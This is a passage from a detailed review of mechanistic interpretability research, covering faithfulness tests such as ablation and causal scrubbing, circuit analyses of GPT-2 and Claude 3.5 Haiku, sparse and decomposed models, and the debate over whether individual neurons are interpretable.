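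The choice of inputs to average over therefore matters. Consider a much-studied task in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave a book to". The model has to predict both that a name comes next and that the name is Ann. Suppose one component outputs 5 when a name is due and 0 otherwise, and that a name is due at 2% of positions in ordinary text. The component's average over the task's sentences is 5. Replacing its output with that average preserves the information that a name is due, so a circuit can pass without this component. The average over all training data is only 0.1, which nearly erases the information, so a circuit has to include the component to pass. Averaging over the task's data is a reasonable way to study how the model chooses between the two names, but it cannot test an explanation of how the model determines that a name is due.

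Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed the problem on small transformers whose algorithms were known because a compiler had written the weights. In one of them, one connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resampling the connection's value from another input preserves this information, while setting it to zero destroys it, so whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on the method. Three automatic circuit-finding methods had seemed partly wrong in an earlier comparison, but its answer key assumed zeros while the methods were based on resampling. When Miller and colleagues matched the answer key to the methods, all three could find the right circuit.

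They also re-tested the published circuit for the name task in GPT-2. Its discoverers had found that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's average lead, which is how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one. That figure changed with the replacement value, the number of sentences in the average, and whether Miller and colleagues ablated components or the connections between them. One version of the test that closely matched the original hypothesis gave a median well above 100%.

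An average can also hide failures on individual inputs, as in this invented example with four prompts:

| Prompt | Full model's lead | Circuit's lead | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 180% |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | −50% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 800% |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 242.5% |

The circuit's average lead equals the full model's, so it scores 100% by the discoverers' measure. But it doesn't match the model on any of the four prompts, and on the second it prefers the wrong name. Averaging the four percentages instead gives 242.5%, mostly because the full model had almost no lead on the fourth prompt. The real circuit also matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and a few of its scores were tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

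### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests where a computation happens, but not what each part computes. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test both. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of steps and states which part of the network performs each one. Suppose a network reads three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D reports whether either check succeeded. The third number and another part, C, supposedly make no difference.

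Now the researcher runs the network on 5, 6, 7. If the explanation is right, A's activation should be interchangeable with its activation on 8, 0, 4, because the first number is above 3 in both. B's replacement activation has to come from a different input, such as 1, 9, 2, and C's can come from any input. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output, choosing these inputs at random and making every kind of swap that the explanation permits. The researcher then measures how much of the network's performance remains. Each added claim permits more swaps, which give the explanation more chances to fail, so a vague explanation passes easily.

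Redwood first tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Scores ran from 0%, the model's performance against shuffled answers, to 100%, its normal performance. The explanation named three attention heads. Adding an account of how two of them worked gave a score of 88%, and adding an account of the third instead gave 84%. With both accounts, the score fell to 72%, so the full explanation was roughly right but missed something. Redwood then tested the simple textbook account of induction heads on a two-layer language model, where the account scored only 35%. Redwood raised the score to 86%, partly by revising the account so that the heads could match three tokens in a row instead of one.

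A wrong explanation can pass causal scrubbing. If every French text in the data is about food, for example, the test cannot distinguish a French detector from a food detector. Some networks also contain parts that suppress a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply. In cases where the rule does apply, these parts only hurt performance, so an explanation that leaves them out can seem to account for more of the performance than it does. Causal scrubbing also takes a lot of computation, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls it impractical for even somewhat complicated explanations because the number of paths through a network grows exponentially.

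Buck Shlegeris, who worked on causal scrubbing, later wrote that it was still by far the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation explains. The method's disappointing results were part of why the team abandoned interpretability a few months later. Shlegeris thinks few others adopted it partly because it makes their explanations look bad. But when another researcher used a version of it to check the published account of a network that does modular addition, the account held up well.

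### When several explanations fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether passing such tests singles out one explanation. They trained networks so small that they could try every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They then looked for interpretations of each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations. They also started from two different algorithms and looked for each in the network's activations. Both fitted perfectly, with a combined 159 possible locations.

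No network had exactly one circuit-based explanation, and the number of explanations grew quickly with network size. The median was 38 for networks with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 for those with five.

In a network with six hidden neurons, many of the 85 circuits must overlap heavily, so the explanations differ less than the totals suggest. The number of circuits also fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several tasks at once, up to four. This suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause, and a language model, which learns far more tasks, may have less of it. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that recognises handwritten digits, so size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. For language models, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proposes measuring how many connections two equally faithful circuits share.

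The network with two copies of its input shows why this happens and what can help. A circuit containing only A passes, and so does one containing only B. They are the same size, so preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help. But if a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, while the circuit containing only B predicts 0. The same experiment on B rules out the circuit containing only A, leaving the correct explanation, which contains both. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

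Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone who only wants to predict or control behaviour may not mind having several explanations. Having several becomes a problem if they agreed on all the old inputs but make different predictions on new ones.

### Controls and uncertainty

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would run the same analysis on the real network and on, say, 20 random ones, count how many random networks score at least as well as the real one, add 1 and divide by 21. If none does, the result is about 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. This needn't take much computation, because researchers can randomise a single block of the network or shuffle the labels without retraining the model.

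Beating a random network shows that training made a difference, but not that the explanation is right. Researchers should also name the rival explanations they considered and say which ones the evidence rules out. If several remain, they should report all of them. For the network with two copies, a researcher who had done only the ablations should write that either pathway is sufficient, not that A is the mechanism. Researchers should also repeat the analysis with different datasets, random seeds and ablation methods, and report how much the answer varies.

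These practices would expose weak explanations, but they wouldn't produce better ones or establish what a score means. Redwood's 72%, for example, comes from a scale on which shuffled answers count as zero. The same explanation would have scored lower if the scale had started from a better baseline. One of the researchers behind causal scrubbing later regretted having thought they knew how to interpret its numbers.

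Shlegeris no longer thinks such measures matter much, because faithful explanations of realistic models seem out of reach. He would instead judge methods that use a model's internals by their performance on practical tasks. These tasks also need controls, because a probe that detects lies on a benchmark could be picking up differences in wording that a random network would preserve just as well.

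## How much of a language model has been reverse-engineered?

Shlegeris helped to produce a well-known attempt at a faithful explanation of a realistic model before concluding that such explanations were out of reach. The attempt covered a single behaviour of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers have since tried to explain larger models, build models that are easier to explain, and find better units of analysis than attention heads.

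### One behaviour in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) discovered the circuit for the name task that Miller and colleagues later re-tested. In this task, called indirect object identification, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences.

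A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues looked for attention heads that carry out this rule by working backwards from the output. They replaced one head's contribution with the one it makes when the model reads a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's preference for the right name fell. They then looked for the heads that influenced the ones that mattered most.

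The circuit starts at the second "John". Some heads there attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they make a last group, the name movers, attend less to John. The name movers therefore attend mostly to Mary and copy that name to the output. They receive mainly the position of the first "John" and only partly the name itself, so the heads use something like a pointer in a computer program.

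The whole circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. Two heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps to reduce the model's loss when it is confidently wrong. Eight others are backups. When Wang and colleagues switched off all three main name movers, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because the backups took over.

Wang and colleagues used their knowledge of the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence like "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the share of cases in which the model favored the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. Inserting a sentence about John instead left it at 0.4%. This result is real evidence for the circuit, although they admit that someone could have thought of the trick without it.

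The analysis left the model's neurons unexplained. The model could still do the task after losing any one layer of neurons other than the first, but not after losing all of them. The circuit also failed its hardest test. If it contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should reduce performance equally. A search for exceptions found sets of heads for which the two results differed by 87% of the model's normal lead, so the full model evidently had other ways to find the name. (The circuit also recovers 87% of the lead, but this is a coincidence.)

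*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) re-examined the task using SAE features, and its results largely matched the 2022 explanation based on attention heads. It also found small differences between the circuits for sentences that begin "Mary and John" and those that begin "John and Mary". Earlier studies had treated these sentences alike, so the 2022 explanation was a little too simple even for this one choice between two names.

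### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's team set out to explain much larger models by studying one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The method produces an attribution graph for each prompt, showing how features influence one another and the model's next token.

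The team starts by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for the model's neurons. Like an SAE, it has a large dictionary of features, but it predicts a layer of neurons' output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single set of activations. Each feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers, so a concept that the model reinforces over several layers can appear as one feature instead of a chain of near-copies.

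The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller 18-layer model, a transcoder with 10 million features had an error of 11.5%. These errors add up across layers. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with features in place of all its neurons, its most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, which excluded those that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.

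To study a particular prompt, the team therefore adds back the part of each layer's output that the features miss, as an "error node" that nobody can interpret. It also fixes the attention patterns, which determine which tokens each head draws on, at their original values. With these changes, the output matches the original exactly no matter how much the features missed, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right.

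Fixing these quantities makes the influence between features easy to calculate, because the input to each feature becomes a sum of earlier features' activations, each multiplied by a weight. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". A "capital" feature contributes 1.2 and an error node 0.3, for a total of 3.5. The graph would show all three contributions, and about 9% of the total would come from the error node, which is unexplained.

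Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the team removes parts that have little influence on the output. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, meaning roughly that features supplied 87% of the inputs that mattered. The default setting left 55 nodes, with a score of 0.70. Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand and test the resulting explanation on the original model.

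In one published example, Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could work out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a more direct association.

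Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing groups of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for naming a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Haiku produce words that were not capitals. They also found features for California using a prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

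The swap is good evidence that the Texas step is real. Some of the other checks depend more on the graph than they appear to. The team holds earlier layers at chosen values during an intervention, so some effects on features in those layers will necessarily match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in what the model writes.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. That figure is the researchers' own judgement, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those, they say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

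Error nodes are one reason for this. A representative graph had a completeness score of 0.80 before any pruning. A stricter score, which counts only influence traced all the way back to the prompt, was 0.61. The problem is much worse for some prompts. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the team couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

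The features may also compute their outputs differently from the neurons they replace. Ameisen and colleagues used their graphs to predict the influence between pairs of features, then ablated one feature in each pair and measured the effect. The predicted influences and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were fairly accurate one layer after a change but became much less accurate over many layers.

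Because the attention patterns are held fixed, a graph also can't show why a head attended to one position rather than another. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that information from option B led to the answer "B", but not how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added explanations of attention patterns based on pairs of features. Gao's group considers this progress, but says the method usually doesn't yield simple attention circuits because the computation is spread over many heads.

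Researchers can easily mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues studied sums of two numbers below 100, where they could plot a feature's activation on all 10,000 possible questions. The plots revealed many mistakes in labels based on ordinary text. For example, a feature they had labeled as representing any sum that ends in 5 was actually for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Nobody can list every possible case for a feature related to refusal or deception, so similar mistakes would be harder to notice.

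Other groups can now check and extend this work. In 2025, Anthropic released software for making the graphs for models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

### Models trained to be easier to read

Gao's group at OpenAI gave up scale to get more exact explanations. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost no weights are zero, so each neuron has many connections. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the group trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a model is less able to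 spread one concept over many neurons.

The group wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

In one task, the model has to end quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that a quotation has begun. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a much later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. A positive value leads to a double mark and a negative one to a single mark.

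The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A node is a very small unit, such as one neuron or one channel inside an attention head. Gao notes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that each head in the 2022 circuit contains 64 such channels. Gao concedes that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the sparse models were built to be interpretable.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The average falls as a list gets longer, which can make the prediction wrong. If each opening bracket counts as 1 and everything else as 0, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 after 10 tokens but only 0.05 after 40. A flat list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 after 10 tokens, so the long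 nested list has a lower average than the short flat one.

The full sparse model did make this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than the circuit's size, because the explanation predicted a surprising failure outside the examples used to find it. But the description of the circuit leaves out 59 attention channels and neurons, and the group doubts anyone could have traced it without knowing the task in advance. The group studied only three circuits in this much detail, and chose ones that looked simple.

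Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The group thinks sparse models will probably never match the most advanced models, and it had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. It hopes instead to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and look for patterns that also occur in larger models.

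Another option is to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. The group trained a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate the activations of each model into those of the other. They could then change a feature in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense one. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but don't yet show that they process it in the same way.

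Follow-up work has looked beyond hand-picked circuits. Gao had written that randomly chosen neurons and connections were much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reported that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained one by one, far more than in dense models. The paper also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable. If only one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, the zeros make up 99.9% of the weights, so the result for non-zero weights is more informative.

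*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used models with about 416 million parameters, trained to suggest steps in computer-checked mathematical proofs. In the sparsest of them, 90% of the weights were zero, leaving about 42 million non-zero. These models are much denser than Gao's sparsest, so they do not show that the original approach has scaled. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists interpretability beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights as an unsolved problem.

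### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition tries to explain an existing model in terms of its own weights, whereas attribution graphs describe a replacement for the model's neurons and weight-sparse training produces a new model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, April 2026) applied parameter decomposition to a complete small language model for the first time.

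The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece measures how far the incoming activations point in one direction and adds a proportional amount of another direction to the output. The pieces and a small remainder add up to the original matrix. Many such splits are possible, so the method uses training to find one in which the model needs as few pieces as possible for any given token.

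Whether a piece counts as necessary depends on the test. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the score for a word and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would look unnecessary in a test that only removes them together, even though removing just one would change the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues require that the model still work when they remove any combination of the supposedly unnecessary pieces, fully or partly. They can't try every combination, so during training they try random ones and also search for those that do the most harm.

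Their model had 67 million parameters in four layers. The method used about 10,000 pieces, and the model needed about 205 of them on an average token. Many pieces responded to recognisable kinds of text. Some pieces in the attention layers stretched across several heads, which suggests that the head, the unit used in the 2022 circuit, is often the wrong unit. In a small demonstration, the researchers rewrote by hand a part of the model involved in predicting emotions.

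To measure how much of the model's ability the pieces preserve, Bushnaq and colleagues compare their performance with that of the original model at earlier points in its training:

| Pieces in use | Prediction error | Equivalent share of the model's training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
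| Only the pieces with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |

With only the needed pieces running, the model predicts text about as well as it did 12% of the way through training. Most of a model's improvement comes early in training, so even a small loss in accuracy lowers this percentage a lot. The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues could find was 10%, from an experiment that replaced just one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features.

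The decomposition also fails under a sustained attack that searches for harmful removals. The model's output still somewhat resembled the original after 20 steps of searching, but it had broken down completely after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't survive every such attack, but nobody has established how much it should survive.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) has since applied a version of the idea to a much larger model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B. It decomposed weights in the model and linked each piece to the features it reads or writes. It also recovered mechanisms behind the 2022 circuit for names. The method learns by reconstructing what happens at the matrix under study, while Bushnaq and colleagues check the model's final output. Focusing on one matrix makes the method easier to apply to large models, but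 small errors there could still matter by the time they reach the output.

### The smallest networks

ARC released AlgZoo partly because it thinks the field has put too little work into fully understanding slightly complicated models. The largest network that ARC more or less understands has 32 parameters and picks the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC used what it had learned to build a version by hand with 99.99% accuracy.

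Part of the 432-parameter network is just as clear. Two of its 16 neurons together keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, the first neuron takes the sum of their previous values. The second takes the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. Given 3, 1 and 5, they behave approximately like this:

| New number | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
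| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The sum is the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative, and the second neuron shows how much the newest number raised that maximum. ARC proved by induction that this works for any length of input, ignoring small deviations in the weights. It could not do the same for most of the other neurons. Readers who took up the challenge have found patterns in more of them, mostly by watching how the network responds to chosen inputs. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to deduce this network's accuracy from its weights even as efficiently as random testing can estimate it.

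ARC argues that because large language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, anyone who hopes to understand those models fully should first be able to understand AlgZoo's small networks. This is a persuasive reason to test methods on them, but smaller networks aren't always easier to interpret. When Gao's group made a sparse model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same, it became more capable and more interpretable. A network with only 16 neurons has little room to handle different jobs separately.

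### How the results compare

| Work | Largest model explained in part or whole | What the explanation covers | Main check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, about 124 million parameters | One choice between two names | Ablating the rest of the network's heads | Neurons, and other routes to the answer |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size not public | Parts of the computation on single prompts | Suppressing and swapping groups of features | Errors, and the causes of attention patterns |
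| Gao's group | Small sparse models of Python code | A few simple coding tasks | Ablating all other nodes, and predicting failures | The rest of the model |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 67 million parameters | Nearly all the weight matrices, split into pieces | Random and deliberately harmful removals | What most pieces do together |
| ARC | 32 parameters | The network's accuracy on its whole task | Deducing accuracy from the weights | Anything much larger |

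Explanations generally become less exact as models get larger. ARC can account for everything that matters to a network's accuracy, but only for a network far smaller than a single attention head in GPT-2. Anthropic's team can give useful explanations of a commercial model's behavior, but only for one prompt at a time and with large parts missing.

None of the published percentages measures how much of a language model has been explained. Wang and colleagues' 87% covers one task, and Lindsey and colleagues' quarter is the share of graphs they judged informative. The 12% from Bushnaq and colleagues comes closest, because it concerns ordinary text and nearly the whole model. But it measures how well a set of pieces reproduces the model's predictions. A person would still have to understand some 10,000 pieces and how they work together, which nobody has done for any language model, even one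 with four layers.

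## Are individual neurons understandable after all?

Researchers who trace circuits in a large model usually replace its neurons with components that are easier to interpret, which loses some accuracy. When Anthropic's team did this throughout an 18-layer model, the model's predictions often changed. The team accepted this because most researchers believed that individual neurons mixed too many concepts to be studied directly. If neurons are understandable after all, the ambitious programme can skip the replacement step and study the original network.

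Cammarata argued that individual neurons are understandable in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Goodfire published in October 2026. The essay reverses Cammarata's earlier view and offers only a working hypothesis, but one OpenAI researcher called it a major moment in the history of science. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the work during talks with Goodfire.

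### The cat-and-car neuron

*推翻一切！*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), describes how Cammarata's team re-examined the neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had originally studied it with feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image step by step to maximise the neuron's activation. The program can take shortcuts, and because InceptionV1 had learned from photographs that included a great many cats and dogs, whiskers and fur appeared in the images. Researchers therefore concluded that the neuron detected animals.

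Cammarata's team kept the program closer to how real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked for images that reduce its activation. They concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. A fox's pointed face, a flame, the front of a car and the spray from a fireboat raise its activation, while round faces, balls and wheels lower it.

*Zoom In* also described a car detector that fed into a group of apparent dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing "car" as a pattern across neurons that had other functions, so that later neurons could read it. This was their example of superposition in a real network. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that pattern. The "dog neurons" respond to symmetrical things facing the camera, as dogs and cars often are in photographs. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition predicts.

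Superposition clearly occurs in small networks trained on synthetic data, so losing a famous example doesn't refute it. But the evidence from real networks was weaker than most of the field supposed. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes another case, in which a network gives every feature its own perpendicular direction, so there is no superposition, but the neurons are still polysemantic because those directions don't line up with individual neurons.

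### Retraining InceptionV1

The last layer of InceptionV1 had been the hardest to interpret, and almost none of its neurons were easy to understand. Cammarata blames the network's architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools that made them look even messier. Since 2014, engineers have found better ways to help deep layers learn. Cammarata retrained the network with these improvements, keeping the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

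Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network with too few neurons should use the same neurons for unrelated things. Instead, neurons in the smaller versions represented broader categories. For example, one neuron represented many kinds of car, while larger versions had several neurons for specific kinds.

In a harsher test described by Leiphone, researchers cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. This layer mostly detects curves, and all signals must pass through it. All ten neurons remained interpretable. One detected curves and rings, replacing ten separate detectors for curves at different angles.

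The squeeze test is weaker evidence against superposition than it appears. In the toy networks, overlap helped only when features were rare. Curves appear in nearly every photograph, though not in every part of it, so the theory doesn't clearly predict overlap in a curve layer. A layer that represents rare, specific concepts would be a better place to look for overlap.

Retraining also produces a different network. The readable last layer shows that a network of this size can be orderly, which is encouraging for designers of new networks, but it can't show that the original was orderly. To investigate that, Cammarata retrained the original architecture and watched the least legible neurons develop.

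### How neurons branch

These neurons seemed to develop new responses by extending existing ones. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and thinks it causes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It later also detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find it responding to a fragment of spelling and a seemingly unrelated phrase.

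Leiphone describes a neuron in an image model that responded to yellow rapeseed flowers, then came to respond to other yellow things, round things, and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

This explanation is appealing, but it's easy to apply too generously. With enough steps, a person can connect almost any two things. Watching a neuron during training guards against this to some extent, because the intermediate steps have to appear in the right order, but someone still has to judge whether each step is reasonable.

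Even if every step in the neuron's development is reasonable, the finished neuron may be awkward to use. Someone who finds it active still has to work out whether the text contains "iy" or a phrase about home repairs. Knowing the neuron's history helps explain why it responds to both, but doesn't show which one is present. Cammarata is right that this is less worrying than arbitrary packing, since a person can at least anticipate related meanings.

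### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's strongest numerical claims come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. They are about poles, the positive and negative signs of a neuron's activation, rather than whole neurons. In models of this kind, a neuron computes two values from its input and multiplies them, so its activation can have either sign. A positive activation adds the neuron's fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it.

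Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. Results were similar in larger models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters.

Counting poles separately makes sense because later layers can distinguish adding from subtracting, but a pole is a simpler unit than a whole neuron. A neuron that responded to tax law at one pole and owls at the other would count as two poles with one main function each. If 90% of poles have one main function, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles meet that standard in about 81% of neurons.

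The percentages also depend on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people around Trump. Another responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Including the weak activations makes both neurons look broader. Cammarata warns against relying on any single score and included one only because early reviewers wanted a rough figure.

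Cammarata had also started the 2023 OpenAI project that found good explanations for only 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons. The jump to 90% comes partly from a different model and partly from a different measure. The 2023 project scored explanations by how well they predicted a neuron's activation, while the new audit counts how many functions a pole has.

Better tools also explain some of the difference. One of Cammarata's own tools listed unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text. In 2023, such mistakes would have made the neuron seem less understandable.

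### Measuring a neuron's importance

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire followed the essay with measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

For every token, researchers kept the most active neurons in the chosen experts and set the weakest 92.2% to zero. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A neuron's strongest activations therefore account for most of its effect on the model's predictions, which helps with interpretation because people find those activations the easiest to describe.

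The 92.2% are still needed, since a neuron that is weak on one token may be essential on the next. A 2.9% rise in error is also larger than it sounds. As a rough comparison, in the 67-million-parameter model that was decomposed into weights, a rise of that size would have taken the error from 2.71 to about 2.79, which is between the levels the model had reached after 27% and 82% of its training. The 2.9% is also an average over ordinary text, so it could hide a large loss on some rare behaviour.

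The same team studied what each neuron does when it activates strongly. They traced which parts of the network drive the neuron and which parts use its output, then grouped the cases where it plays the same role into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for instance, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

Defining a neuron's job by how the network uses it is better than judging whether two texts seem related, because it gives the researcher less freedom to invent a connection. But the rare modes could be the ones that matter to someone trying to rule out dangerous behaviour, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

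### Testing the descriptions

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each one. A second model, the judge, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when distinguishing passages that activated the neuron from random text.

Comparing against random text makes the test easy. If the Colorado neuron were described as "places in the western United States", the judge could probably tell its passages from random text, but not from passages about Utah. The score is also a poor guide to how often the judge would be right when it flags a passage in ordinary use, where most neurons are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. In 100,000 passages, it would correctly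 flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, and wrongly flag 4,995 others.

In a harder test, the judge had to simulate the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers ablated the neuron, substituted the simulated activations, and measured how much of the damage from ablation this repaired. The simulation repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. If ablation raised the error by 10 units and the best available substitute could undo 8 of them, a score of 73% would mean undoing about 5.8.

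This is close to the test of faithfulness that Gao wants the field to use, and it's much better evidence than a plausible label. But it covers only the range in which the neuron is strongly active, and it tests each neuron's description separately. Replacing thousands of neurons at once would let errors build up from layer to layer, as they did with Anthropic's features.

The agents' descriptions were also good enough for writing new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that only summarised the strongest known examples probably wouldn't make that possible. But the test can't reveal other triggers that nobody has thought of.

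Even an accurate description of a neuron can be misleading. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes how neuroscientists drew unreliable conclusions when they inferred a mental process from activity in part of the brain, because no part is tied to a single function. Similarly, knowing that a neuron is active on stories about deception doesn't establish that the model is deceiving anyone.

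### What neurons write

Before the dispute, most researchers labelled a neuron by looking at the text that activates it. In a November 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what the neuron contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" on two different questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the Gospel of John. Judged only by these inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic, and an automated description of when it activates didn't mention John.

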